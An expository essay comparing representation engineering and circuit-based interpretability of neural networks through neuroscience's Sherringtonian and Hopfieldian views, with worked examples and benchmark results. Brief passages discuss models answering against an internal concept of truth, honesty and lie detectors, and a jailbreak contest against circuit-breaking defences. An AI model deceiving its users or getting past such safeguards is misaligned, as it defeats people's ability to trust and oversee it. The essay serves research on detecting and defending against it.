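# Representation engineering and circuits: top-down and bottom-up explanations of neural networks

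## Two views from neuroscience of how brains produce thought

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, learn from data, and nobody writes the rules they follow. To explain what a trained network does, researchers can start from its wiring (which parts act on which others) or from patterns of activity across many parts. Neuroscientists face the same choice about brains. In 2023 the AI researcher Andy Zou and colleagues borrowed neuroscientists' terms for this choice when they proposed "representation engineering", which starts from patterns of activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have focused more on wiring.

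A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list on. Each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and the whole list at one layer for a given input is that layer's *activation*. An activation of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A *representation* is a pattern of activation that carries information about something, such as whether a statement is true. It is often a direction in this space. If *v* is a vector of length one in that direction and *a* is the activation, then *a·v* (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far the activation extends in that direction. This number may be high for true statements and low for false ones. The same network can also be described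 as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A *circuit* is a subgraph whose parts and connections together produce a given behaviour.

### Barack and Krakauer's two views

In *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021), the philosopher David Barack and the neurologist John Krakauer described two positions they thought were largely implicit in neuroscience. They named one after Charles Sherrington, who in the early twentieth century explained reflexes by the nerve cells that carry them. They named the other after John Hopfield, who in the 1980s showed how a network could compute with activity distributed over all its units. The knee jerk shows the appeal of Sherrington's model. Krakauer told Rutt in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that when a muscle is stretched, sensory fibres carry a signal to the spinal cord, motor neurons there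 make the muscle contract, and one can draw the whole circuit on a whiteboard. He then asked what the equivalent diagram would be for understanding the word "justice".

Barack and Krakauer state the two views precisely by using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated three levels of questions about any system that processes information. The computational level, which Barack and Krakauer rename "ecological", covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues sort proposals for making AI safer by the same levels, and doubt that any one level will suffice. Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disagree about the algorithmic and implementational levels.

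In the Sherringtonian view, a network of nodes with weighted connections produces thought. Each node transforms the signals it receives and sends the result to specific other nodes. The nodes are neurons and the connections are synapses, and a full account includes cell types, neurotransmitters and local wiring. In the Hopfieldian view, representational spaces are basic, and the brain computes by moving through one space or transforming it into another. These spaces arise from the combined activity of a population of neurons. If each neuron's firing rate has its own axis, the state of the population is a point, just as the activation of a layer is in an artificial neural network. Recordings often show that this point stays on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, which neuroscientists call a neural manifold.

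Despite the name, a Hopfieldian in Barack and Krakauer's sense need not think that the brain is a Hopfield network. A Hopfield network is one particular model, in which all the neurons drive one another until the network settles into a stable pattern, or attractor. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield's work, explains that these patterns are the network's memories and that learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. Barack and Krakauer also picture representations as basins of attraction.

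The two camps rank explanations differently. Suppose a ball breaks a window. Barack and Krakauer call the ball's velocity and momentum, and the brittleness of the glass, first-level explainers of the break. The way somebody threw the ball explains its velocity, and the molecular structure of the glass explains its brittleness, so the throw and the molecular structure are second-level explainers. Every level is essential, but explaining the brittleness does not make the molecular structure a first-level explainer of the break. The ranking also depends on the question. If somebody asks why the glass was brittle, its molecular structure is a first-level explainer. For cognition, Sherringtonians put neurons and their detailed connections at the first level, while Hopfieldians put the properties of neural spaces there.

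Either view can be used to describe a well-known experiment on decisions. A monkey watches a field of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reports the common direction by looking at one of two targets. A Sherringtonian describes the decision as a chain of signals between neurons. Neurons in area MT of the visual cortex respond to motion in their preferred direction and send signals to neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). The LIP neurons add up the difference in activity between left-preferring and right-preferring MT neurons over time, so their own firing rises. The first group of LIP neurons to reach a threshold determines where the monkey looks.

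A Hopfieldian starts with the population of neurons. An MT neuron matters because its firing helps determine the population's position in a space, and that position represents the motion. Many individual LIP neurons do not accumulate evidence, but their combined activity does. In the prefrontal cortex, during a similar task, experimenters found that the accumulating evidence appeared as movement through a space with one axis for the choice and another for the strength of the motion. Barack and Krakauer mention that other groups had already challenged the findings about LIP, so the chain may not be the best explanation a Sherringtonian could offer.

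Their favourite Hopfieldian explanation comes from a memory study by Rigotti and colleagues. Monkeys saw two pictures in sequence. After a delay, they had to either judge whether a second sequence matched the first or pick the original two pictures, in order, out of three. Many neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex had "mixed selectivity", meaning they responded to combinations of task and picture. To estimate how many dimensions the population's activity had, the researchers counted how many ways of sorting the task conditions into two groups a classifier could learn from it. The activity had fewer dimensions when the monkeys made errors than when they answered correctly.

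When a population of neurons loses dimensions, it loses distinctions it could have acted on. For example, if four points sit at the corners of a square and opposite corners share a colour, no straight line separates the colours, but a flat plane can if one corner is lifted into a third dimension. Barack and Krakauer therefore explain the errors by a property that no single neuron has. However, the gap between correct and error trials vanished when the researchers left nonlinear mixed selectivity out of the analysis. A Sherringtonian could reply that individual neurons do the mixing, because of the inputs they receive, and that the mixing creates the dimensions. On Barack and Krakauer's ranking, that reply supplies only a second-level explainer.

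Both camps accept that neurons and populations matter, and Barack and Krakauer call a plain contrast between them "facile". Sherringtonians can accept population codes and low-dimensional manifolds, as long as the specific circuitry behind them comes first in the explanation, and Hopfieldians can accept that one influential cell sometimes drives a whole population. Barack and Krakauer allow that findings about populations count against the Sherringtonian view only if attempts to explain those findings by local circuits fail.

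### The case for starting with populations

Barack and Krakauer argue that a single neuron can compute "exclusive or" (A or B but not both). Critics of Sherrington's approach often say it cannot, since the earliest artificial neurons could not. In Barack and Krakauer's example, neuron C receives input from A with weight −1 and from B with weight +1, and fires when the sum, ignoring its sign, exceeds 0.5. A alone gives −1, B alone gives +1 and both together give 0, so C fires when exactly one of them is active. Experimenters have observed this computation in human cortical neurons. But the approach scales poorly, because a brain that worked this way throughout would need three dedicated cells for every such distinction.

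If only individual nodes carry meaning, the brain also needs more circuits. A wave for help and a wave hello may use the same movement, but each reason for waving would need its own nodes and its own path to the arm. One neuron could instead represent several things at different firing rates, such as "bear" in one range and "briar" in the next, but the rest of the brain might not be able to use such an awkward code. Whole thoughts are even harder to represent. It seems implausible that a single node represents "snow is white", but if three nodes represent "snow", "is" and "white" separately, nothing represents the whole thought.

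This argument depends on the premise that a Sherringtonian can assign meaning only to single nodes. Barack and Krakauer think the premise follows from explaining cognition by dedicated circuits, but it is hard to reconcile with what they concede about population codes. Without the premise, the problem of whole thoughts is much weaker, though the question of what comes first in the explanation remains.

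Some single neurons seem to represent something on their own. Grid cells, in a brain region used for navigation, fire whenever the animal stands at a corner of an imaginary, regular triangular grid covering its surroundings. Barack and Krakauer answer that the population comes first here too. In their view, the problem of tracking one's position has a best solution at the level of the neural space, and grid cells develop in a network once it has learned that solution. They add that a neuron's firing can correlate with something without computing it.

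Barack and Krakauer see the brain's specialised wiring as a harder problem for the Hopfieldian view. Specific pathways, which genes may partly determine, connect dozens of brain regions, and it is fair to ask why a brain that ran on population dynamics would need such pathways. They write that the Hopfieldian's best option is to treat the wiring as a second-level explainer of visual processing: the population dynamics of each region explain the processing, and the wiring helps to explain those dynamics. This defends the view, but the same defence would work against almost any discovery about wiring. They also concede that sense organs and the spinal cord work in Sherrington's way, so signals must enter and leave Hopfieldian systems through node-to-node circuits. They say that a theory of this interface is still missing.

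Barack and Krakauer then consider how the disagreement might be resolved. Hopfieldians might replace Sherringtonians, as in the scientific revolutions that Thomas Kuhn described. Sherringtonians might reduce the population findings to connections between cells, a hope that Barack and Krakauer see in research on insect brains but do not share. Or each view might explain different parts of the brain, with circuits accounting for old and specialised structures such as the brainstem, and populations for newer and more flexible ones. The two views might also be reconciled through a shared set of basic operations that neurons and populations can both perform, but Barack and Krakauer consider those operations second-level explainers at best.

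They want a new science that starts from Hopfieldianism and treats single neurons and populations as different ways of implementing computations. It might build its spaces from activity at any scale, from molecules to the whole brain. They start from Hopfieldianism because it applies more broadly. One can describe any node-to-node system as moving through a space, whereas some systems may have no node-to-node description. But if a kind of description fits every system, we learn little about how a particular system works from the fact that the description fits it.

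### What a Hopfieldian explanation must supply

Neuroscientists commonly call any signal a representation if it carries information and guides behaviour. Barack and Krakauer also require a representation to be about something, to be capable of being right or wrong, and to combine with other representations. The system must produce and use it, and it must be "detachable", meaning that it can occur without its usual cause. Activity in the inferotemporal cortex, for example, tracks whether a picture shows an aeroplane. To count as a representation of aeroplanes in their sense, that activity would also have to occur when somebody plans a trip or recalls last summer's flight, and in 2021 they thought nobody had yet gathered such evidence.

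They also require an explanation of behaviour to identify the transformations that create, change and delete representations, and to describe how neurons carry them out. They offer the planning of arm movements as a model. Before a monkey reaches, activity in its premotor cortex follows a trajectory to a state that fits the coming movement, and this state sets the starting point for a second system, which executes the reach. They admit that Hopfieldians lack a general mathematical theory of such operations, and that describing these operations as linear dynamics does not connect them to the problem the animal has to solve.

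The word "representation" is a recurring problem. Krakauer complained to Rutt that people use it interchangeably for psychological and neural facts. In a discussion that The Transmitter published in 2025, Rosa Cao did not mind neuroscientists using the word for things that have little to do with mental representations. She objected only to switching between the two senses and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't". Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do keep the two senses separate.

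### Linking manifolds to wiring

Barack and Krakauer both spoke at a debate on the two views at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference in August 2023. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) proposed the debate in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. They wrote that the Hopfieldian view had yet to incorporate the different jobs of different cell types, the tuning of single neurons and its uses, and the mechanisms that give rise to representational spaces. They left open whether to merge the views, let the Hopfieldian view absorb the Sherringtonian one, or keep both.

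Some researchers who work on manifolds see less conflict between the two views. In *A neural manifold view of the brain*, Perich and Narain define a manifold as the collective states possible for a population of neurons under its constraints, which include how the neurons are connected. *Neural manifolds*, an essay in The Transmitter by a researcher in the field, treats the choice between manifolds and single neurons as a false dichotomy, but still holds that the processes behind behaviour exist at the population level. The essay's best evidence is an experiment by Sadtler and colleagues, who used a brain-computer interface to show that manifolds limit how monkeys can change their own neural activity.

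Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) gave a stronger reply in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*. They cite Barack and Krakauer for the extreme view that understanding cognition through circuits is unnecessary and perhaps impossible. This is a harsh reading, since Barack and Krakauer call every level of explanation essential. Langdon, Genkin and Engel argue that manifolds and circuits are inseparable. They say a manifold without a mechanism is only a statistical description, which can change with the method of analysis and is of little help in predicting what an intervention would do.

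Their main example is the fruit fly's sense of direction. Neurons arranged in a circle in the fly's brain carry a single bump of activity, which moves around the circle as the fly turns, so the population's states form a ring. More than twenty years earlier, theorists had proposed wiring that would produce this. In their proposal, nearby cells excite one another, inhibition everywhere else prevents a second bump, and "rotation cells" with lopsided connections push the bump left or right. Anatomists who reconstructed the fly's wiring with an electron microscope found cells that fit the proposal. In mice, the population's states also form a ring, but the cells are scattered and nobody yet knows the wiring.

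The ring alone would not have revealed the fly's circuit, because circuits with quite different connections can produce almost the same low-dimensional activity. Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026) found this in models of spiking neurons in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*. Circuit structure still affected the dynamics and the mix of single-neuron properties in their models, so recordings can help to tell candidate circuits apart.

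The joint activity of grid cells lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Langdon and colleagues stress that the torus keeps its shape across surroundings and even during sleep, when the senses supply little input, and they infer that wiring maintains this shape. Barack and Krakauer, by contrast, had used grid cells to argue that the population comes first.

In the cortex, where neurons have mixed selectivity, a circuit may consist of connections between whole patterns of activity. In the simplest case, the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i* equals *mᵢnⱼ*, where *m* and *n* are lists with one entry per neuron. Activity along the direction *n* then drives activity along the direction *m*, although no single connection stands out. Langdon and Engel (2025) tested this idea in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, using artificial networks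 of 50 units trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They modelled a network's activity *y* as *Qx*, where *x* is the activity of a small circuit with eight nodes and the matrix *Q* spreads each node over all the units. In the small circuit, the nodes for the cue inhibited whichever signal was irrelevant. Although they fitted the model using only activity and behaviour, the small circuit's connections matched the network's real weights, compressed through *Q*, with a correlation of 0.89. When they weakened the connections that suppressed colour, the network began to respond to colours it should have ignored, as expected from the small circuit.

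They also trained a linear decoder, a simple classifier that AI researchers call a linear probe, to read the motion from the same network's activity. The decoder found a strong motion signal even on trials where only colour mattered, but that signal did not drive the network's choices. By Barack and Krakauer's standard, the signal was information but not a representation, because the network did not use it.

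The two methods disagreed in the same way on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In earlier analyses based on correlation, irrelevant signals appeared almost undiminished, while in the latent circuit they were suppressed. This evidence is weaker because Langdon and Engel could not alter the monkeys' connections, and the subspace they identified covered only 11 and 7 per cent of the variance in the two animals' activity. They could check one prediction, that irrelevant signals would be less suppressed on trials where the monkeys chose wrongly, and it held in both animals.

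## The case for explaining models through representations

Neuroscientists usually record from a small sample of an animal's neurons, while AI researchers can read and overwrite any activation in a network they run themselves. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used this access to apply a Hopfieldian approach to large language models. They want to understand and control the representations of high-level concepts, such as honesty, without first working out the mechanisms underneath.

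### The argument from emergence

Zou and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability on the Sherringtonian side, since it explains networks through connections between neurons or features (meaningful units of a network's activity, usually directions in activation space). They think the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex phenomena, because complex systems have emergent properties, which their parts lack and which someone studying only the parts can miss. They doubt that it would be useful to derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or to understand a program from its assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor carries out), even though both are possible in principle. They think representation engineering is no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry.

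They also make the stronger claim that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully "even in principle", because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This seems to conflict with their concession that representations can be derived from interactions among neurons. The two statements are compatible if "circuit" means a small set of dedicated connections. If a circuit may include any number of parts, the whole network counts as one, and the objection can only be that such a circuit is too big to be useful.

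Their last argument, about control, is that changing one low-level mechanism often has diffuse, unexpected effects on the rest of a system. They therefore recommend working from the top down, as safety engineers often do. But changes to representations can have side effects too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) is a benchmark built largely to measure these effects in five popular methods of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or removing one.

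Zou and colleagues called for research on both representations and circuits, and for "staircases" between the two levels, a term they took from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) also said that combining the approaches could be interesting. His example of emergence was the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking any of its particles. The law is an example of a successful top-down explanation, but statistical mechanics also explains why the details of the particles average out. Nobody has a comparable theory for identifying which high-level variables are enough to predict what a language model will do.

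Dan Hendrycks, the last author of the 2023 paper, and Laura Hiscott take a stronger position in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that a short explanation of a large model is probably impossible. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may have to fit in a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, something far simpler could presumably replace the model. An explanation that keeps only the main features loses the edge cases, where the risks often are.

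This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model at once. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can ignore most of what the weights contain. It also applies to representation engineering, because a direction in activation space is only a few thousand numbers and may miss the edge cases too.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that mechanistic interpretability has a poor track record. They cite a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, that only partly explained how the model performs one task. They also cite sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and which Google DeepMind researchers deprioritised in March 2025. Their other examples include saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input, and feature visualisation, which looks for inputs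 that activate a given neuron. In 2023 Zou and colleagues had listed both as approaches separate from mechanistic interpretability, so part of the record belongs to other methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should spend less on mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail, though researchers need not stop altogether.

### From contrasting prompts to a reading vector

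Zou and colleagues' basic method is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which they compare to a brain scan. To find a direction for truthfulness, a researcher collects question-and-answer pairs that vary in how true they are and puts each into a template with an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in the answer. The template ends just before the model would state that amount, and the researcher records the activation at the last token. In a test with the concept of utility, accuracy fell sharply without the template.

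To study a process such as lying, the researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and records its activations at every token of the response.

Next, the researcher sorts the activations into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and scales the differences to the same length. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Zou and colleagues call this direction the reading vector. The researcher scores a new activation by taking its dot product with the reading vector.

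Suppose each activation has only two numbers. One true statement gives (3, 1) and its false partner (1, 0), while a second true statement gives (4, 4) and its false partner (2, 3). Both pairs differ by (2, 1). We reverse the order of the second pair so that the differences average to zero, which gives PCA the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1). These lie on a single line, and the reading vector along it, scaled to length one, is *v* = (2, 1)/√5. PCA does not determine which end of the line means "true", so we need a few labelled examples to choose the sign. A new activation of (3, 2) then scores (3×2 + 2×1)/√5 = 8/√5, or about 3.58, if we ignore the full method's normalisation of new activations.

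The same vector can also be used for control. Adding *v* to (3, 2) gives about (3.89, 2.45) and raises the score by one, while subtracting it lowers the score by one. Subtracting the part of the activation that lies along *v* removes the direction altogether and leaves an activation that scores zero: (3, 2) − (8/5)(2, 1) = (−0.2, 0.4).

A reading vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction for every input, so Zou and colleagues also tried "contrast vectors". They run the same input under two opposed instructions and use the difference between the resulting activations. This works better but needs more than three times the computation when the model answers. A third method, LoRRA, trains a small change to the model's weights that moves its activations towards the desired ones, and adds almost no computation after training.

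### Four kinds of evidence

A direction may track a concept without the model using it. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of experiment:

- Correlation: does the score predict the concept, including on data unlike the examples used to find the direction?
- Manipulation: does strengthening or suppressing the activity change what the model does? If so, the activity has a causal effect.
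- Termination: does performance drop when the activity is gone? If so, the activity was necessary.
- Recovery: after removing the concept completely, does restoring only this activity bring performance back? If so, the activity is sufficient.

They applied the first three, but not recovery, to utility, which roughly means how pleasant a situation is. They used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and pairs of scenarios in which one was better than the other. For instance, forgetting one's mask at a pet store ranks above forgetting it at a nursing home.

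For the manipulation test, the researchers cut off 250 scenarios partway through and had the model continue each one twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A separate program judged which continuation had the more positive sentiment. Sentiment is only a stand-in for utility, since a continuation could be judged more positive just for its cheerful tone.

They compared five ways of finding the direction. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, predicted utility best but had little or no effect on the model's writing. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" worked for prediction and control, but removing the resulting direction caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA did well on all three tests, as did a method that sorts activations into two clusters and uses the direction between their centres. The best direction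 overall was the difference between the average activations for better and worse scenarios, but computing it requires labels.

A companion write-up, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, reports results for the 7-billion-parameter version. Logistic regression reached about 83 per cent accuracy and the "Love" minus "Hate" direction about 78 per cent, while random directions reached about 60 per cent in the later layers. The write-up also used a stricter removal test, in which the researchers deleted a direction and then trained a fresh classifier on new data to see whether it could still recover utility. It usually could, although deleting the difference in averages or the first component of the paired differences removed much of the information. Plain PCA and clustering did poorly on this test. The researchers suspected that logistic regression picks up correlations in the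 data that later layers of the model do not use.

### Truthfulness in the 2023 experiments

The paper's best-known results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Standard multiple-choice scoring takes the model's answer to be the option to which it assigns the highest probability as text. Zou and colleagues compared this with prompting the model to rate each option's truthfulness in words, and with scoring the options by a reading vector. They derived the vector from three sets of examples, or stimuli.

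| Accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat (%) | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| Reading vector, first stimulus set | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| Reading vector, second stimulus set | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| Reading vector, third stimulus set | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

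These models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. On average, the reading vector beat asking the model by roughly 10 to 13 points, but most of that gain came from the smallest model, where asking barely helped. In the 13B model, the reading vector from one stimulus set did no better than asking (49.6 against 50.3 per cent), and those from the other two did only 3 or 4 points better.

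Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and often answer against it, which they call dishonesty. The consistent concept has fair support, since three unrelated stimulus sets gave similar results. The charge of dishonesty goes further than the data, because a popular misconception can be probable text whether or not the model "believes" it. The gap shows that information about truth was available and that the standard scoring did not use it. Langdon and Engel found something similar in their small networks, where a decoder could read a motion signal that had no influence on the choice.

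Zou and colleagues also admit that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than the average, because the first component sometimes captures a superficial feature of the examples. Suppose that the first number in an activation tracks the length of the statement and the second tracks truth. In four pairs, the true statement is always 1 higher on truth, but it is longer in two pairs and shorter in the other two. If the pairs are labelled, we can subtract the false statement's activation from the true one's each time, which gives (4, 1), (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (−4, 1). The average is (0, 1), the direction for truth. Without labels, random ordering might reverse one pair of each kind. The differences would then vary most along the first number, and PCA would return (1, 0), the direction for length.

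### What the method adds to linear probes

The blogger Scott Alexander praised the paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* that Alexander had overstated its results. Linear probes were already well known, and Greenblatt thought the paper did not show that LAT adds much to them for reading a model's state. In the utility experiment, the ordinary probe read utility at least as well as LAT. He was also unimpressed that LAT often works without labels, because somebody still has to build a dataset that varies mainly in the right concept, which in practice is much like labelling it.

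Hendrycks had answered a similar objection by pointing out that the paper's directions can also edit the model. Greenblatt accepts that ordinary probes are probably bad at editing models. But for catching a model doing something bad, he sees little reason to care whether the detector can also steer the model, unless this makes it more reliable in new situations. He expects a moderate improvement at best. For controlling a model, he wants a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of good behaviour. He still credits the paper with a clear framework, with using reading and control to check each other, and with showing in more cases than before that labels can be unnecessary.

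The TruthfulQA results give Hendrycks's reply only modest support. Adding a reading vector raised accuracy under standard scoring from 31.0 to 34.1 per cent in the 7B model and from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent in the 13B model. Contrast vectors raised accuracy much more, to 47.9 and 54.0 per cent, but they are computed from a new pair of prompts for each input and are not the directions used for reading.

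Greenblatt also questions what the honesty vector measures. He guesses that it detects whether the text involves lying rather than whether the model is about to lie. Zou and colleagues report behaviour that fits this guess. Their lie detector also responded when a model discussed the consequences of lying, and their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. They acknowledge that the immorality detector may not reliably track intent.

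*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing many methods on 500 concepts in two small Google models. For detection, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LAT scored 0.712, a linear probe 0.940 and the difference in averages 0.942. For steering, another language model graded the outputs from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. LAT scored 0.127, the probe 0.098 and the difference in averages 0.239, while prompting the model scored 0.894. LAT's slight advantage over the probe in steering weakly supports Hendrycks's point, but both methods steered poorly.

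This is not quite a test of the full 2023 procedure, because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random and took them from ordinary instructions and responses, without the template that asks about the concept. Many of their concepts concerned particular words or phrases, whereas Zou and colleagues studied concepts such as honesty. The results are strong evidence against unlabelled PCA as a general-purpose tool, but weaker evidence about its use with carefully designed prompts. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns detection and steering together. Its steering score was 0.543, close to prompting in the smaller model but well behind it in the larger one.

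### Later work and its limits

In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) trace many of the method's limits to the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks encode high-level concepts at least approximately as directions in their activations. They find good support for the weak version, that some concepts are encoded this way, and much less for the strong version, that all are. A network may also represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. Adding a vector for one feature then disturbs others, and several vectors added at once can strengthen or cancel one another. Wu and colleagues saw a side effect of this general kind. With every steering method they tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

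The most practical successor is "circuit breaking", which, despite its name, does not involve tracing circuits. Zou said in his talk that researchers identify representations that lead to harmful outputs and train the model so that its processing breaks down when it enters them. In a public contest to "jailbreak" 25 models, or trick them into breaking their rules, entrants got past all the models without this defence in about the first hour, while some models with it were still unbroken after a month. The entrants could only send prompts, and Zou expected that people with access to a model's internals could probably still break it. Hendrycks, who posts on the Alignment Forum as Dan H, thought it possible that a detector trained on activations would do about as well, and said that he did not mind which method won. That is close to Greenblatt's view that simple classifiers may be enough.

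### How Hopfieldian is representation engineering?

Barack and Krakauer require a Hopfieldian explanation to identify transformations between representations, and a single fixed direction does not identify any. It may show that a model's state lies towards the "true" end of a line, but not how the state got there or what the next layer does with it. The manipulation test meets another of their requirements, because it can show that the system uses the information.

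Zou and colleagues say they want to put transformations between representations at the centre of analysis, and they begin to do so. They plot how activations diverge, token by token, as a model processes better and worse scenarios. They also extract separate directions for probability, utility and risk, and compute risk a second way, by weighting possible losses by their probabilities. The two measures rise together, especially in the earlier layers. This is evidence that the three representations are consistent with one another, but because the researchers combined probability and utility themselves, it does not show that the model computes risk from them.

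Hendrycks, again writing as Dan H, also stretches the word "representation" to include a model's weights as well as its activations, which is why LoRRA qualifies as representation engineering. But weights are the connections between a network's nodes, which is where a Sherringtonian would start, so under this definition editing those connections can count as a top-down method.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to follow the neuroscience more closely. Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and they describe this reasoning as movement between representation spaces. To find these spaces, they record a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "let's think step by step", subtract the second set from the first, and apply PCA to the differences. They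 keep only the first component in each layer, so each "space" is a single line and the method is very close to LAT. They leave attractors and state spaces to future work.

Hu and colleagues then added these directions to the model's activations in place of the instruction. On grade-school maths problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 73.3 per cent on its own, 74.5 per cent with the instruction and 74.8 per cent with the directions. On a task that involves tracking a coin through a series of flips, it scored 68.9 per cent on its own, 90.5 per cent with the instruction and 76.4 per cent with the directions, so the directions recovered only about a third of the instruction's gain. To track the coin, a model has to update its state at each flip, and adding a fixed direction cannot by itself supply those updates.

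## Replies from circuit researchers and from those who want both levels

Few circuit researchers seem to have answered Zou and colleagues directly. The case for circuits comes mostly from general defences of mechanistic interpretability. One of the clearest, Chris Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), appeared a few months before Zou and colleagues' paper. Olah, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, asks why anyone would begin with tiny pieces of a network when the questions people care about concern whole models. He answers that researchers easily reach wrong conclusions about networks, because so much computation goes on inside a network that some of it will correlate with almost any plausible hypothesis. A researcher who starts from a hypothesis will therefore often find support for it even if it is wrong.

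His example is a vision model that recognises dogs. Such models reliably contain a dog-head detector, and the layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A linear probe trained on one of those earlier layers will find a "dog head" direction, although the model has not yet combined these features.

Steering would not expose the mistake. Adding that direction to the earlier layer's activations strengthens the snout, fur and eye signals, and a later layer then detects a dog head. The direction would pass Zou and colleagues' tests of correlation and manipulation but still give the wrong idea of where and how the model forms the concept. We would have to look at the connections between the layers to correct that.

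Olah thinks studying circuits can settle such questions because claims about a small enough circuit can be judged by mathematical reasoning, although each claim covers very little of what a model does. He therefore wants circuits to serve as a foundation. Researchers would mostly work with larger structures, but could check any claim about them by reducing it, with effort, to claims about circuits. Zou and colleagues doubted that anyone should study a program through its assembly code. Olah agrees that programmers do not work that way, but he values being able to check something at that level.

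Olah's essay also discusses the ideal gas law, Zou's example of emergence. Olah points out that the law breaks down when the gas condenses into a liquid, and that predicting such exceptions requires a finer-grained theory. He thinks research on circuits has begun to provide one for language models. For example, when components called "induction heads" form during training, they cause a visible bump in the curve of the model's prediction error. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

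The strength of this foundation depends on how much of a model the known circuits explain. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participants guessed that strict induction accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of what induction heads contribute to a model's predictions. Their best example was the explanation that a component of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, suppresses copying. This explanation recovered 77 per cent of the component's contribution, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 per cent.

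The sceptical side of the dialogue wanted explanations of large models to recover about 99 per cent of performance. If we measure performance from a baseline in which each part's output is replaced by its average, GPT-2 is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could then recover nearly all of GPT-4's performance and leave out everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2. The other side replied that the dangerous differences may lie in a few crucial places, which an explanation could cover without reaching 99 per cent overall. That is possible, but we could not tell from the overall percentage whether it had covered them.

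### Circuits made of directions

Much current mechanistic work no longer starts from neurons, although Zou's talk tied the mechanistic view to them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have increasingly turned to features. By their definition, a feature must both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. The nodes of a circuit may be features or whole components of the model. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) likewise list features as the basic unit of mechanistic interpretability.

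In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of a circuit made of features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature. "Texas" and "capital" then trigger "Austin".

A connection between two such features links whole directions. Suppose an early part of the model adds the "Texas" direction *u* to the activation with strength *α*, and a later feature reads the activation along the direction *r*. If nothing changes the signal in between, the first feature contributes *α*(*u·r*) to the second. With *u* = (0.6, 0.8), *r* = (0.8, 0.6) and *α* = 2, the contribution is 2 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 1.92. Each of the two neurons carries half of this, so the connection involves both. Langdon and Engel's small circuits also linked whole patterns of activity.

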